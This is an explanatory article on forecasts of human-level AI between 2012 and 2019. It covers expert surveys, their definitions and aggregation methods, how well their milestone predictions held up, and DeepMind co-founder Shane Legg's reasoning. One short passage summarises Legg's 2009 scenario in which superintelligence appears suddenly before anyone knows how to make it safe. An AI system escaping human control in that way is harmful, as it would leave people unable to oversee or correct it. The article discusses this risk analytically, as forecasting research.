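# Forecasts of Human-Level AI from 2012 to 2019

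## What was being forecast, and what deep learning had done by 2019

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of mental work a person can do. Between 2012 and 2019, AI researchers, founders of AI companies, celebrities, government panels and people worried about the technology's dangers all estimated how far off it was. Their answers ranged from about ten years to never.

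The goal of human-level AI is as old as the field. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, traces it to a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College on machines that would use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Two years later Herbert Simon, who took part in the project, expected machines to reach human intelligence "in a visible future". But programs that worked in the laboratory were useless outside it, funders lost patience, and researchers split the goal into separate problems such as vision and speech. By 2006 few of them expected to see it met. At a conference for the Dartmouth project's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom,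 2016) reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

### What the words mean

The forecasters did not all have the same thing in mind, and some of their disagreement comes from that.

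When Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, they thought the term "human-level" was too elusive for a questionnaire and likely to put some people off. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which were associated with particular camps. Instead they coined *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, for a system that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later saw that "most" was ambiguous, since it could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could drive, clean, sell and keep accounts might do the jobs of a large share of workers but only a small share of professions.

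*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) also used the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as achieved only when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that did nine-tenths of all jobs about as well as an average employee, at twice the wage, would be HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition but would fall far short under this one. "Every task" also includes physical work such as surgery and folding laundry, so this forecast is partly about robots.

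Müller and Bostrom's survey produced an earlier date than Grace and colleagues' survey, as one would expect. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 as their median date (the year by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival). Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, and the combined answer was 45 years from then, or about 2061.

It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the definition, because the two surveys polled different people and combined their answers differently. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used the easier wording with a larger group of AI and robotics experts, and the AI experts' median was still 2061. The Grace survey itself provides better evidence that wording matters. A subset of its respondents got a different question, about when machines would be able to carry out any *occupation*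 better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made of tasks, so the answer should have been about the same as for tasks, but it was 122 years.

Neither definition requires anyone to use the machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey that also set the "every task" test, included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An HLMI date is therefore a guess about when somebody could build the machines, and laws or habit might keep people in their jobs for years afterwards. Forecasts can also change when the definition doesn't. In the same survey, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year with the test unchanged.

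*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the laboratories' name for human-level AI. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This falls between the two survey definitions, because the machines must outperform people, as in the Grace survey, but only in most work rather than all of it. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, given to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI's co-founder listed starting companies, making business deals and writing books as things AGI would do, and thought it might help with lawmaking. He treated more precise surgery and automated scientific experiments as steps on the way to AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which would be much harder to test.

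*Superintelligence*, as Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It might follow human-level AI quickly if machines that good at research designed better machines, which then designed better ones still, a process the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent saw a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty, so the same person could consistently expect HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence around 2070. People who disagreed about timelines in this period were often talking about different milestones. A researcher who said superintelligence was remote was not necessarily making a claim about when machines would match an ordinary professional.

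### Dates, ranges and probabilities

A forecast can be a single year, a range of years, or a probability distribution, which gives the chance of arrival by each year. Khatchadourian reported a rough distribution from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of never arriving. That leaves a 65% chance that it arrives after 2030.

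Survey designers can estimate a respondent's probability distribution by fixing the probability and asking for the year ("by what year is there a 50% chance?"), or by fixing the year and asking for the probability ("what is the chance within 25 years?"). A consistent respondent would give the same distribution either way. Grace and colleagues used both framings and found that the answers implied different distributions. They had no good evidence on which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

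A survey's headline date also depends on how its answers are combined. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year up to 5000. The median answer for the 50% point was 2040, but a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081. Both figures exclude answers of "never", which 7 of the 170 respondents gave for the 50% point and 28 gave for the 90% point. Both survey teams told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the forecasts would not apply if there were a war or a long halt to research.

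A forecast that names a single year is easy to mark right or wrong, but a probability is harder to judge because a 25% chance is compatible with either outcome. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Sutton's 25% will score 0.06 if human-level AI has not arrived by 2030 and 0.56 if it has. A forecast of 2% would score almost zero in the first case and 0.96 in the second. One event yields only one score, which is not enough to judge a forecaster's skill.

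"Decades away" is harder to score than either, because it can mean twenty years or ninety. If someone said it in 2015, the arrival of human-level AI before about 2035 would prove them wrong, but its continued absence after that would not. People who make this forecast also usually don't define what they mean by human-level AI. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away", which conveys little beyond his attitude. Müller and Bostrom noted another reason for suspicion, which is that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them.

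Even a definite forecast can be hard to judge. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image was among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio answered that the network had only associated objects with words and did not understand the picture. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked Khatchadourian, "How do you decide?"

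### From AlexNet to GPT-3

These are the events that forecasters of the period were reacting to, along with the one that closed it:

- **2012:** AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- **2013:** DeepMind, a London start-up, showed a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score.
- **2014:** Google bought DeepMind.
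- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory.
- **2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
- **2017:** Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that handles all the words of a passage in parallel and underlies nearly all later language models (models trained to predict the next piece of text).
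- **2019:** OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs.
- **2020:** OpenAI released GPT-3, a model of the same kind more than a hundred times larger, which could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet before he co-founded OpenAI, later divided the period at the same point. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five years an age of scaling.

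The first item on the list, AlexNet's result in the ImageNet contest, was on its face a narrow result about sorting photographs. ImageNet is a database of more than 15 million labelled pictures, and it had drawn little notice since its release in 2009, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In the yearly contest, programs assigned pictures to a thousand categories, and an answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

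Most vision researchers had believed that a good system needed careful hand design by people who understood the task. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that a leading conference had rejected a neural-network paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it offered no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet, the network they built, learned what it needed from 1.2 million examples. The basic method dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked enough labelled data and computing power. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, and the team's experiments suggested that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

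I think that last remark did the most to change forecasts.

If progress depends on chips and data, people can extrapolate from past growth, as OpenAI did with training compute in 2018, but nobody can say when a new idea will come. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, gave Khatchadourian a second reason. If the brain is a million separate evolved tricks, one for smells, another for faces and so on, then human-level AI is very far off, because engineers have built few of them. It could be closer if the brain runs on a couple of dozen general mechanisms. Vision had seemed likely to need a million tricks, but it turned out not to. Mitchell no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes".

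None of this showed that the method would lead to general intelligence, and at first researchers doubted that it would work even on related problems such as locating objects within a picture. Those doubts faded within a year or two, as similar networks became the dominant approach to object detection, speech recognition and then translation. According to Brockman, accuracy on a standard image benchmark rose from 75% in 2011 to about 98% in 2017, compared with roughly 95% for people. But Khatchadourian observed that in 2015 AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Optimists and sceptics could both find support in this record.

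### Where AI stands in late 2026

The leading public models now include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) ranks close together. Their most striking results are in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, with a proof in the checking language Lean. AI also does a growing share of AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The gaps are still large. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that these systems can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*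 (Patel, 2026) argues that models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. Folding laundry at human speed is still a prediction for 2027, so HLMI in the "every task" sense has not been reached.

Informed people still disagree widely about how far off human-level AI is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on November 27, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. Erdil traces most of their disagreement to whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of computers could speed up AI research enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. His median date for full automation is 2040, the same year that Müller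 and Bostrom's respondents gave for their easier target more than a decade earlier. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years without becoming dramatically different in nature.

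## What AI researchers said when surveyed, 2012 to 2019

In five surveys from this period, researchers asked AI experts when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom ran the first in 2012 and 2013. Grace and colleagues polled machine learning researchers in 2016, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh polled AI and robotics experts early in 2017 for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, reported answers from attendees of AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a survey they had conducted mostly in the autumn of 2019.

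| Survey | Replies | What the machines must do | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts and 101 roboticists; no response rate | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
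| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 complete, of 406 (40%) | 90% or 99% of the tasks people do for pay, at least as well as a typical human | 2043 (90%), 2068 (99%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 (20%), of which 296 usable | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

These dates are fairly close together, given how much the definitions vary, but individual answers within each survey varied much more. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the standard deviation of the 50% date is 153 years.

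### Two medians from one survey

People quote Müller and Bostrom's result as both 2040 and 2050, and both figures are in the paper. The survey covered four groups. The median was 2048 among the 43 respondents from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2040 among the 72 from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence. It was 2050 both for the 26 respondents from the Greek association for AI and for the 29 from the hundred most cited authors in the field.

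The median of all 170 replies is 2040, largely because 42% of them came from participants in the AGI conferences, who were committed to building general AI. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. A few people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each group. Their abstract gives the date as "around 2040-2050". The 2050 figure better represents the opinion of leading AI researchers, though it is based on 29 people.

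Walsh made this complaint in 2017 and tested it by using Müller and Bostrom's definition to survey authors from two general AI conferences, and authors and distinguished members of the robotics profession. He thought recent advances in deep learning might have brought the date closer, but expected specialists outside the AGI community to be more cautious. Their forecasts were about two decades later than those of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Walsh also invited readers of a news article about a poker-playing program to take part. The 548 who did gave a median of 2039, similar to what the experts had answered in 2012 and 2013.

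The AGI conferences can't account for the whole difference, because even the most cited authors said 2050, 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts. The answer form may explain some of the rest. Müller and Bostrom's form offered years up to 5000, whereas Walsh offered six dates between 2025 and 2100, plus "after 2100" and "never", and interpolated between them. His experts' median dates for a 90% chance are 2109 and 2118. Both are later than the last date he offered, so they depend on an assumption about what "after 2100" means, which the paper does not state.

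### Etzioni's poll and Ford's interviews

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought worries about superintelligence were misplaced and distrusted Müller and Bostrom's sample. In March 2016 he had the AAAI, the field's main American society, put a single question to 193 of its fellows, members recognized for long records of important work. The question, as given in *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, was when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of the word. Eighty fellows replied, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

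The most common answer covered every date from 2042 onward. One fellow commented, in a remark reprinted by BioEdge: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen the same answer. The question also didn't include probabilities, so a fellow who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within 25 years had no way to express it.

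MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni, pointed out that Müller and Bostrom's data would have predicted his result. More than half of their respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and superintelligence would come later. This seems right. Etzioni's poll does add that a quarter of respondents said never, whereas only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's had said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI.

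For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford, a writer on automation, interviewed 23 prominent people in the field and asked each for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Five declined to answer. According to Packt, the book's publisher, many of the interviewees said the path was too uncertain and the number of obstacles unknown. Of the 18 who answered, only two let Ford print their names, and they gave the earliest and latest dates. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200.

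Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* reported an average of 2099, although several people had named a year within the next two decades. Late guesses can raise the average of such a small group, but without Brooks the mean would still be 2093, so a good number of the anonymous experts must have given dates in the next century. Ford chose his interviewees for their eminence, and the group is too small to represent anyone else.

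### How wording moves the date

In the 2016 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task much sooner than every occupation. Those asked about tasks gave a combined forecast of a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A different group was asked about occupations, and their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122.

The two forecasts are inconsistent if both groups understood the questions as written. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so anyone who sees a 50% chance of the first by 2061 must see at least a 50% chance of the second by then. The respondents as a group put that 50% chance of machines doing every occupation at 2138, 77 years later.

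The regional results suggest that the inconsistency did not arise because the two questions went to different kinds of people. Respondents who took their first degree in North America gave 74 years for all tasks and 169 for all occupations, while those who took it in Asia gave 30 and 104. Both groups were inconsistent in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The survey also asked about particular jobs, including that of AI researcher. The North American answer for that job was 124 years, which implies that machines would be better than people at every task for half a century before they could replace AI researchers. Perhaps naming a job makes people think of everything its holder does in a week, while "every task" stays abstract. Either way, respondents seem to have formed an opinion when they saw the question rather than reported a settled belief about the future.

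Forecasts also depend on how much human work AI must be able to do, which is reasonable. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues raised the target from 90% to 99% of paid human tasks, the same respondents' median forecast moved from 25 years away to 50, or from the 2040s to the 2060s. For the 90% target, requiring a single "broadly capable" system instead of a collection of separate systems added about seven years.

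Answers also depend on whether a survey gives a probability and asks for a year, or gives a year and asks for a probability. In the 2016 data, respondents given fixed probabilities gave dates about 29% closer than those given fixed years. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019. They describe it as 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 applies to the logarithm of the number of years, so the reduction is about 43% (e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57). That would turn a forecast of 50 years into one of 28 or 29. Nobody has established why this happens.

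### From individual answers to one curve

Surveys of this kind usually present their result as a rising curve that gives the chance of human-level AI by each year. Each respondent supplies only three points, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, and the analysts build the curve from these points in two steps.

Grace and colleagues first fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with adjustable shape and scale, to each respondent's three points. They chose the shape and scale that minimized the squared distances between the curve and the points.

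To combine the curves, they averaged their heights year by year. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the chances that the respondents give for arrival by year t, the group's chance is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

If three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 5%, the group's average for 2050 is 45%, and its median date is the later year when the average reaches 50%. An averaged curve mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. The 2016 survey's figure of a 10% chance by 2025 could mean that everyone thought early arrival unlikely but possible, or that one person in ten was sure of it.

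Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of all the shape numbers and the median of all the scale numbers, then drew a single curve from the two. This method is less sensitive to extreme respondents, and they cite evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts. But the two medians can come from different people, so the curve may not match any respondent's opinion. For HLMI, the two methods give similar dates from the 2016 data, 2061 with averaging and 2058 with medians. But for one question about Atari games, the 2016 answers give a median date of about 2025 by one method and late 2033 by the other.

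Neither method can represent an answer of "never", because a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually. Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the later surveys in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and stressed how many judgement calls the two steps involve.

### Who answered

One objection to all of these surveys is that people who think human-level AI is near, or at least worth discussing, are more likely to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". He had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences they surveyed. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three responded. Two of the three came from the list of most cited authors, and both expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. This goes against the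 objection, but two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The 2018 survey provides better evidence that the choice of venue matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited at two mainstream conferences and at a joint conference on human-level AI. Their regression, which controls for job, region and gender, implies that respondents from the human-level AI conference expected a single system able to do 99% of human tasks in less than half the time the others did. They were also more certain. This supports Walsh's complaint about the 2012 sample and is a reason to prefer surveys sent to every author at a large general conference.

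Slate Star Codex, a blog widely read by people interested in AI risk, thought the survey by Grace and colleagues was a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion because the invitation did not mention the subject. Recipients therefore had little basis for deciding whether to answer. The team also looked up the careers of 399 people who had not replied. On average, these nonrespondents had more citations than the respondents (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). The paper calls such differences small, which understates the gap in citations. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected human-level AI, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the results.

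Respondents' forecasts varied with where they had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, and those with one from North America within 74 years. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction three years later, though it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. The regions agreed about nearer milestones, such as truck driving, which both expected machines to be able to do in 10 or 11 years. No one has explained the difference over HLMI. It is wider than the gap between any two surveys in the table, so the published median depends heavily on how many people from each region replied.

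AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace answers critics of the survey she has now run four times, reports that researchers who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average to respond in 2023. These researchers expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would have produced an earlier date. People who worry about self-selection usually assume it would have produced a later one.

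Keeping a survey invitation vague cannot correct for who chose to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. People who thought the whole approach hopeless mostly went into other work, so they were not invited to take part.

### Which of the 2016 predictions came early and which late

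AI researchers might know nothing useful about the future of AI, even if a survey sampled them perfectly. Grace and colleagues raised this problem, citing a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude extrapolation did. They replied that progress in technologies such as computer chips and solar power has been quite regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are irregular, and that an average of many forecasts usually beats one from a person picked at random. They also asked when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, so that the forecasts could be tested. Respondents expected 20 of the milestones within ten years.

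By January 2022, AI had clearly reached two of these milestones, both earlier than forecast. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top poker players in July 2019, several months before the 2016 median. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the full set of Atari games in March 2020, at least five years before the 2016 median for that task. Zhang and colleagues had asked about Atari again five or six months before that announcement, and their respondents still predicted 2024, about four years too late.

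Other milestones came later than expected. Respondents had expected a program to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2019, sooner than anything else on the list, but none had done so by the start of 2022. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but in late 2026 folding at human speed was still predicted for the following year. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four milestones would be reached by January 2022. Two had been, a difference well within chance, so the forecasts showed no sign of being too cautious overall up to that point.

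Progress in language and mathematics has come sooner than the 2016 respondents expected. They expected machines to write a high-school history essay worth a good grade by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it at the end of 2022. They expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 34 years, and to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals in 43 years. According to Mowshowitz, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 10 years after the survey. The research milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, so it is debatable whether AI has fully met it, but the forecast of about 2060 looks far too late.

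Researchers surveyed in 2019 had already begun to correct these forecasts, giving earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones that appear in both surveys. The Putnam date came forward by 29 years and the date for a *New York Times* bestseller by 25, from 2059 to 2034. The date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved, from 2058 to 2060, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also went back to the people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them individually. These respondents had moved their HLMI date from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift could be noise. In the new sample, respondents' milestone forecasts had no significant correlation with their HLMI dates, so most of them seem not to have based their HLMI forecast on the milestones.

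More recent tests have given mixed results. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and if its proof counts as AI's work even though a mathematician shared in it, the quarter who gave 30% score badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar error. The median expert predicted that the best system in 2026 would reach 14% accuracy on a set of hard programming problems, which the institute soon judged a substantial underestimate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different group, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom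 expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. That is some evidence for listening to people with short timelines, but one year of good benchmark forecasts is little evidence that they are right about 2030.

AI Impacts does not claim that the surveys are reliable forecasts. Grace defends them on the grounds that governments and companies rely on some guess about the future whatever they do, and that a few thousand informed guesses are often better than a decision-maker's unstated one. Müller and Bostrom had said that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not make well-founded predictions. By that standard, the surveys succeeded, because they showed that AI researchers had no common view and that a large share of them took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within their lifetimes.

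### Repeat surveys since 2022

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the 2016 survey in summer 2022 with almost the same questions. It is a better comparison with 2016 than the 2019 survey, for which Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the definition of human-level AI. The median forecast in 2022 was 2060, which differed from the 2016 median by only about one year, although GPT-3 had come out between the two surveys.

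The jump to 2047 came in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027, according to an AI Impacts table. The team had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 replies, up from 738, so a change in who answered could explain some of the shift.

The newest result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) answered its questions in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before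 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier medians. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so the typical expert saw roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and interpolating between them gives a date of about 2057. That is only four years earlier than the date from 2016, even though this panel did not require the machines to do any physical work.

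## What the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI expected

In December 2009, nearly three years before AlexNet, a postdoctoral researcher in London, Shane Legg, forecast on his blog when human-level AI would arrive. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean of his distribution. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. The next year he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and at the end of 2011 he repeated the forecast unchanged. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave a median date about 33 years later than Legg's.

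The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI followed the technology closely, but they also had to persuade investors and recruits that AGI was worth attempting, so the reasoning behind their predicted dates is important. Legg explained his reasoning in more detail than the others.

### Legg's reasons

The date was older than the post. Legg wrote in 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview from 2023, asked him where it had come from, and Legg traced it to about 2001, when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil. (Kurzweil later gave the earliest date in Martin Ford's book of interviews, 2029.)

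Legg took from Kurzweil the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially, computing power for at least a few decades. As both grew, an algorithm that could use them would become more valuable, so more people would look for one. Any improvement in the algorithm would then make chips and data more valuable and attract further investment. Legg also calculated that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

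Legg could make this argument in 2001 because it doesn't depend on knowing how intelligence works. Its weak point is the threshold of a lifetime's worth of data. People learn a great deal from far less data than a language model needs, so there is no obvious reason why a model trained on a lifetime's worth would match a person. By 2023 models had passed the threshold, but Legg told Patel that they still lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it. He called the amount of data a first unlocking step.

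In the 2009 post, Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. He thought the main problem was finding the right algorithms, and that faster machines would help with the search and make inefficient algorithms usable.

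In 2022, two years later than Legg predicted, Frontier became the first machine to pass 10^18 operations a second on the benchmark he used, which tests high-precision arithmetic. The fastest machine at the end of 2025 was below 2 × 10^18, so his figure for 2030 looks far too high. But neural networks can be trained with much less precise arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which xAI assembled in 2024, can do roughly 10^20 of these simpler operations a second, so Legg was, if anything, too cautious about the machines that AI companies would build.

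Legg's argument about algorithms drew on a year he spent among neuroscientists. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI. Part of it learned from rewards, apparently through temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists already used in which the learner predicts how much reward is coming and revises the prediction as events unfold. Experts told him they would understand this system within ten years. The cortex was much harder, and Legg expected neuroscientists to be of little help with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would independently develop generative models (models that learn to produce data like their training data) good enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI within ten years.

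That guess has held up well. GPT-2, from 2019, was a generative model of text, and today's leading systems descend from models of that kind. Legg named several candidate methods, including deep belief networks, liquid computation models and slow feature analysis, but the leading systems use none of them. He could infer from trends that somebody would find a scalable method, but not which method it would be.

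Legg had also described a more dangerous version of this future in a London talk two months before the blog post. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises the talk. Legg suggested that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like designs, and that some would get promising results and then access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop machine. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly, when nobody had a practical theory of how to make it safe.

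In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected to Legg's confidence. He argued that if other people who knew as much about AI and neuroscience would give very different dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before putting 90% on an 18-year window. He named the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one such person. Legg answered that he knew few people who followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave dates similar to his. He admitted that this sample was quite likely biased, and it surely was, because people who already think AGI is near have the most reason to study all three.

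### What the forecast implies

In 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, conditional on nothing "crazy" happening, such as a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The distribution of the waiting time itself has a peak followed by a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year (the mode) comes before the median, and the median before the mean.

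Counting from 2009, Legg's mode of 2025 is 16 years and his mean of 2028 is 19 years:

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 16

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 19

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.19, so σ is about 0.34 and μ about 2.89. The median is e^μ, or 17.9 years, which means a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2027. σ and μ also determine the rest of the curve, which can be compared with Legg's own statements.

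| | Log-normal with mode 2025 and mean 2028 | What Legg said |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2021 | 2018 (in 2011) |
| 50% chance by | 2027 | 2028 (in 2011) |
| 90% chance by | 2037 | 2050 (in 2011) |
| 90% range, leaving 5% at each end | 2019 to 2040 | not given |
| Narrowest 90% range | 2018 to 2038 | 2018 to 2036 (in 2009) |

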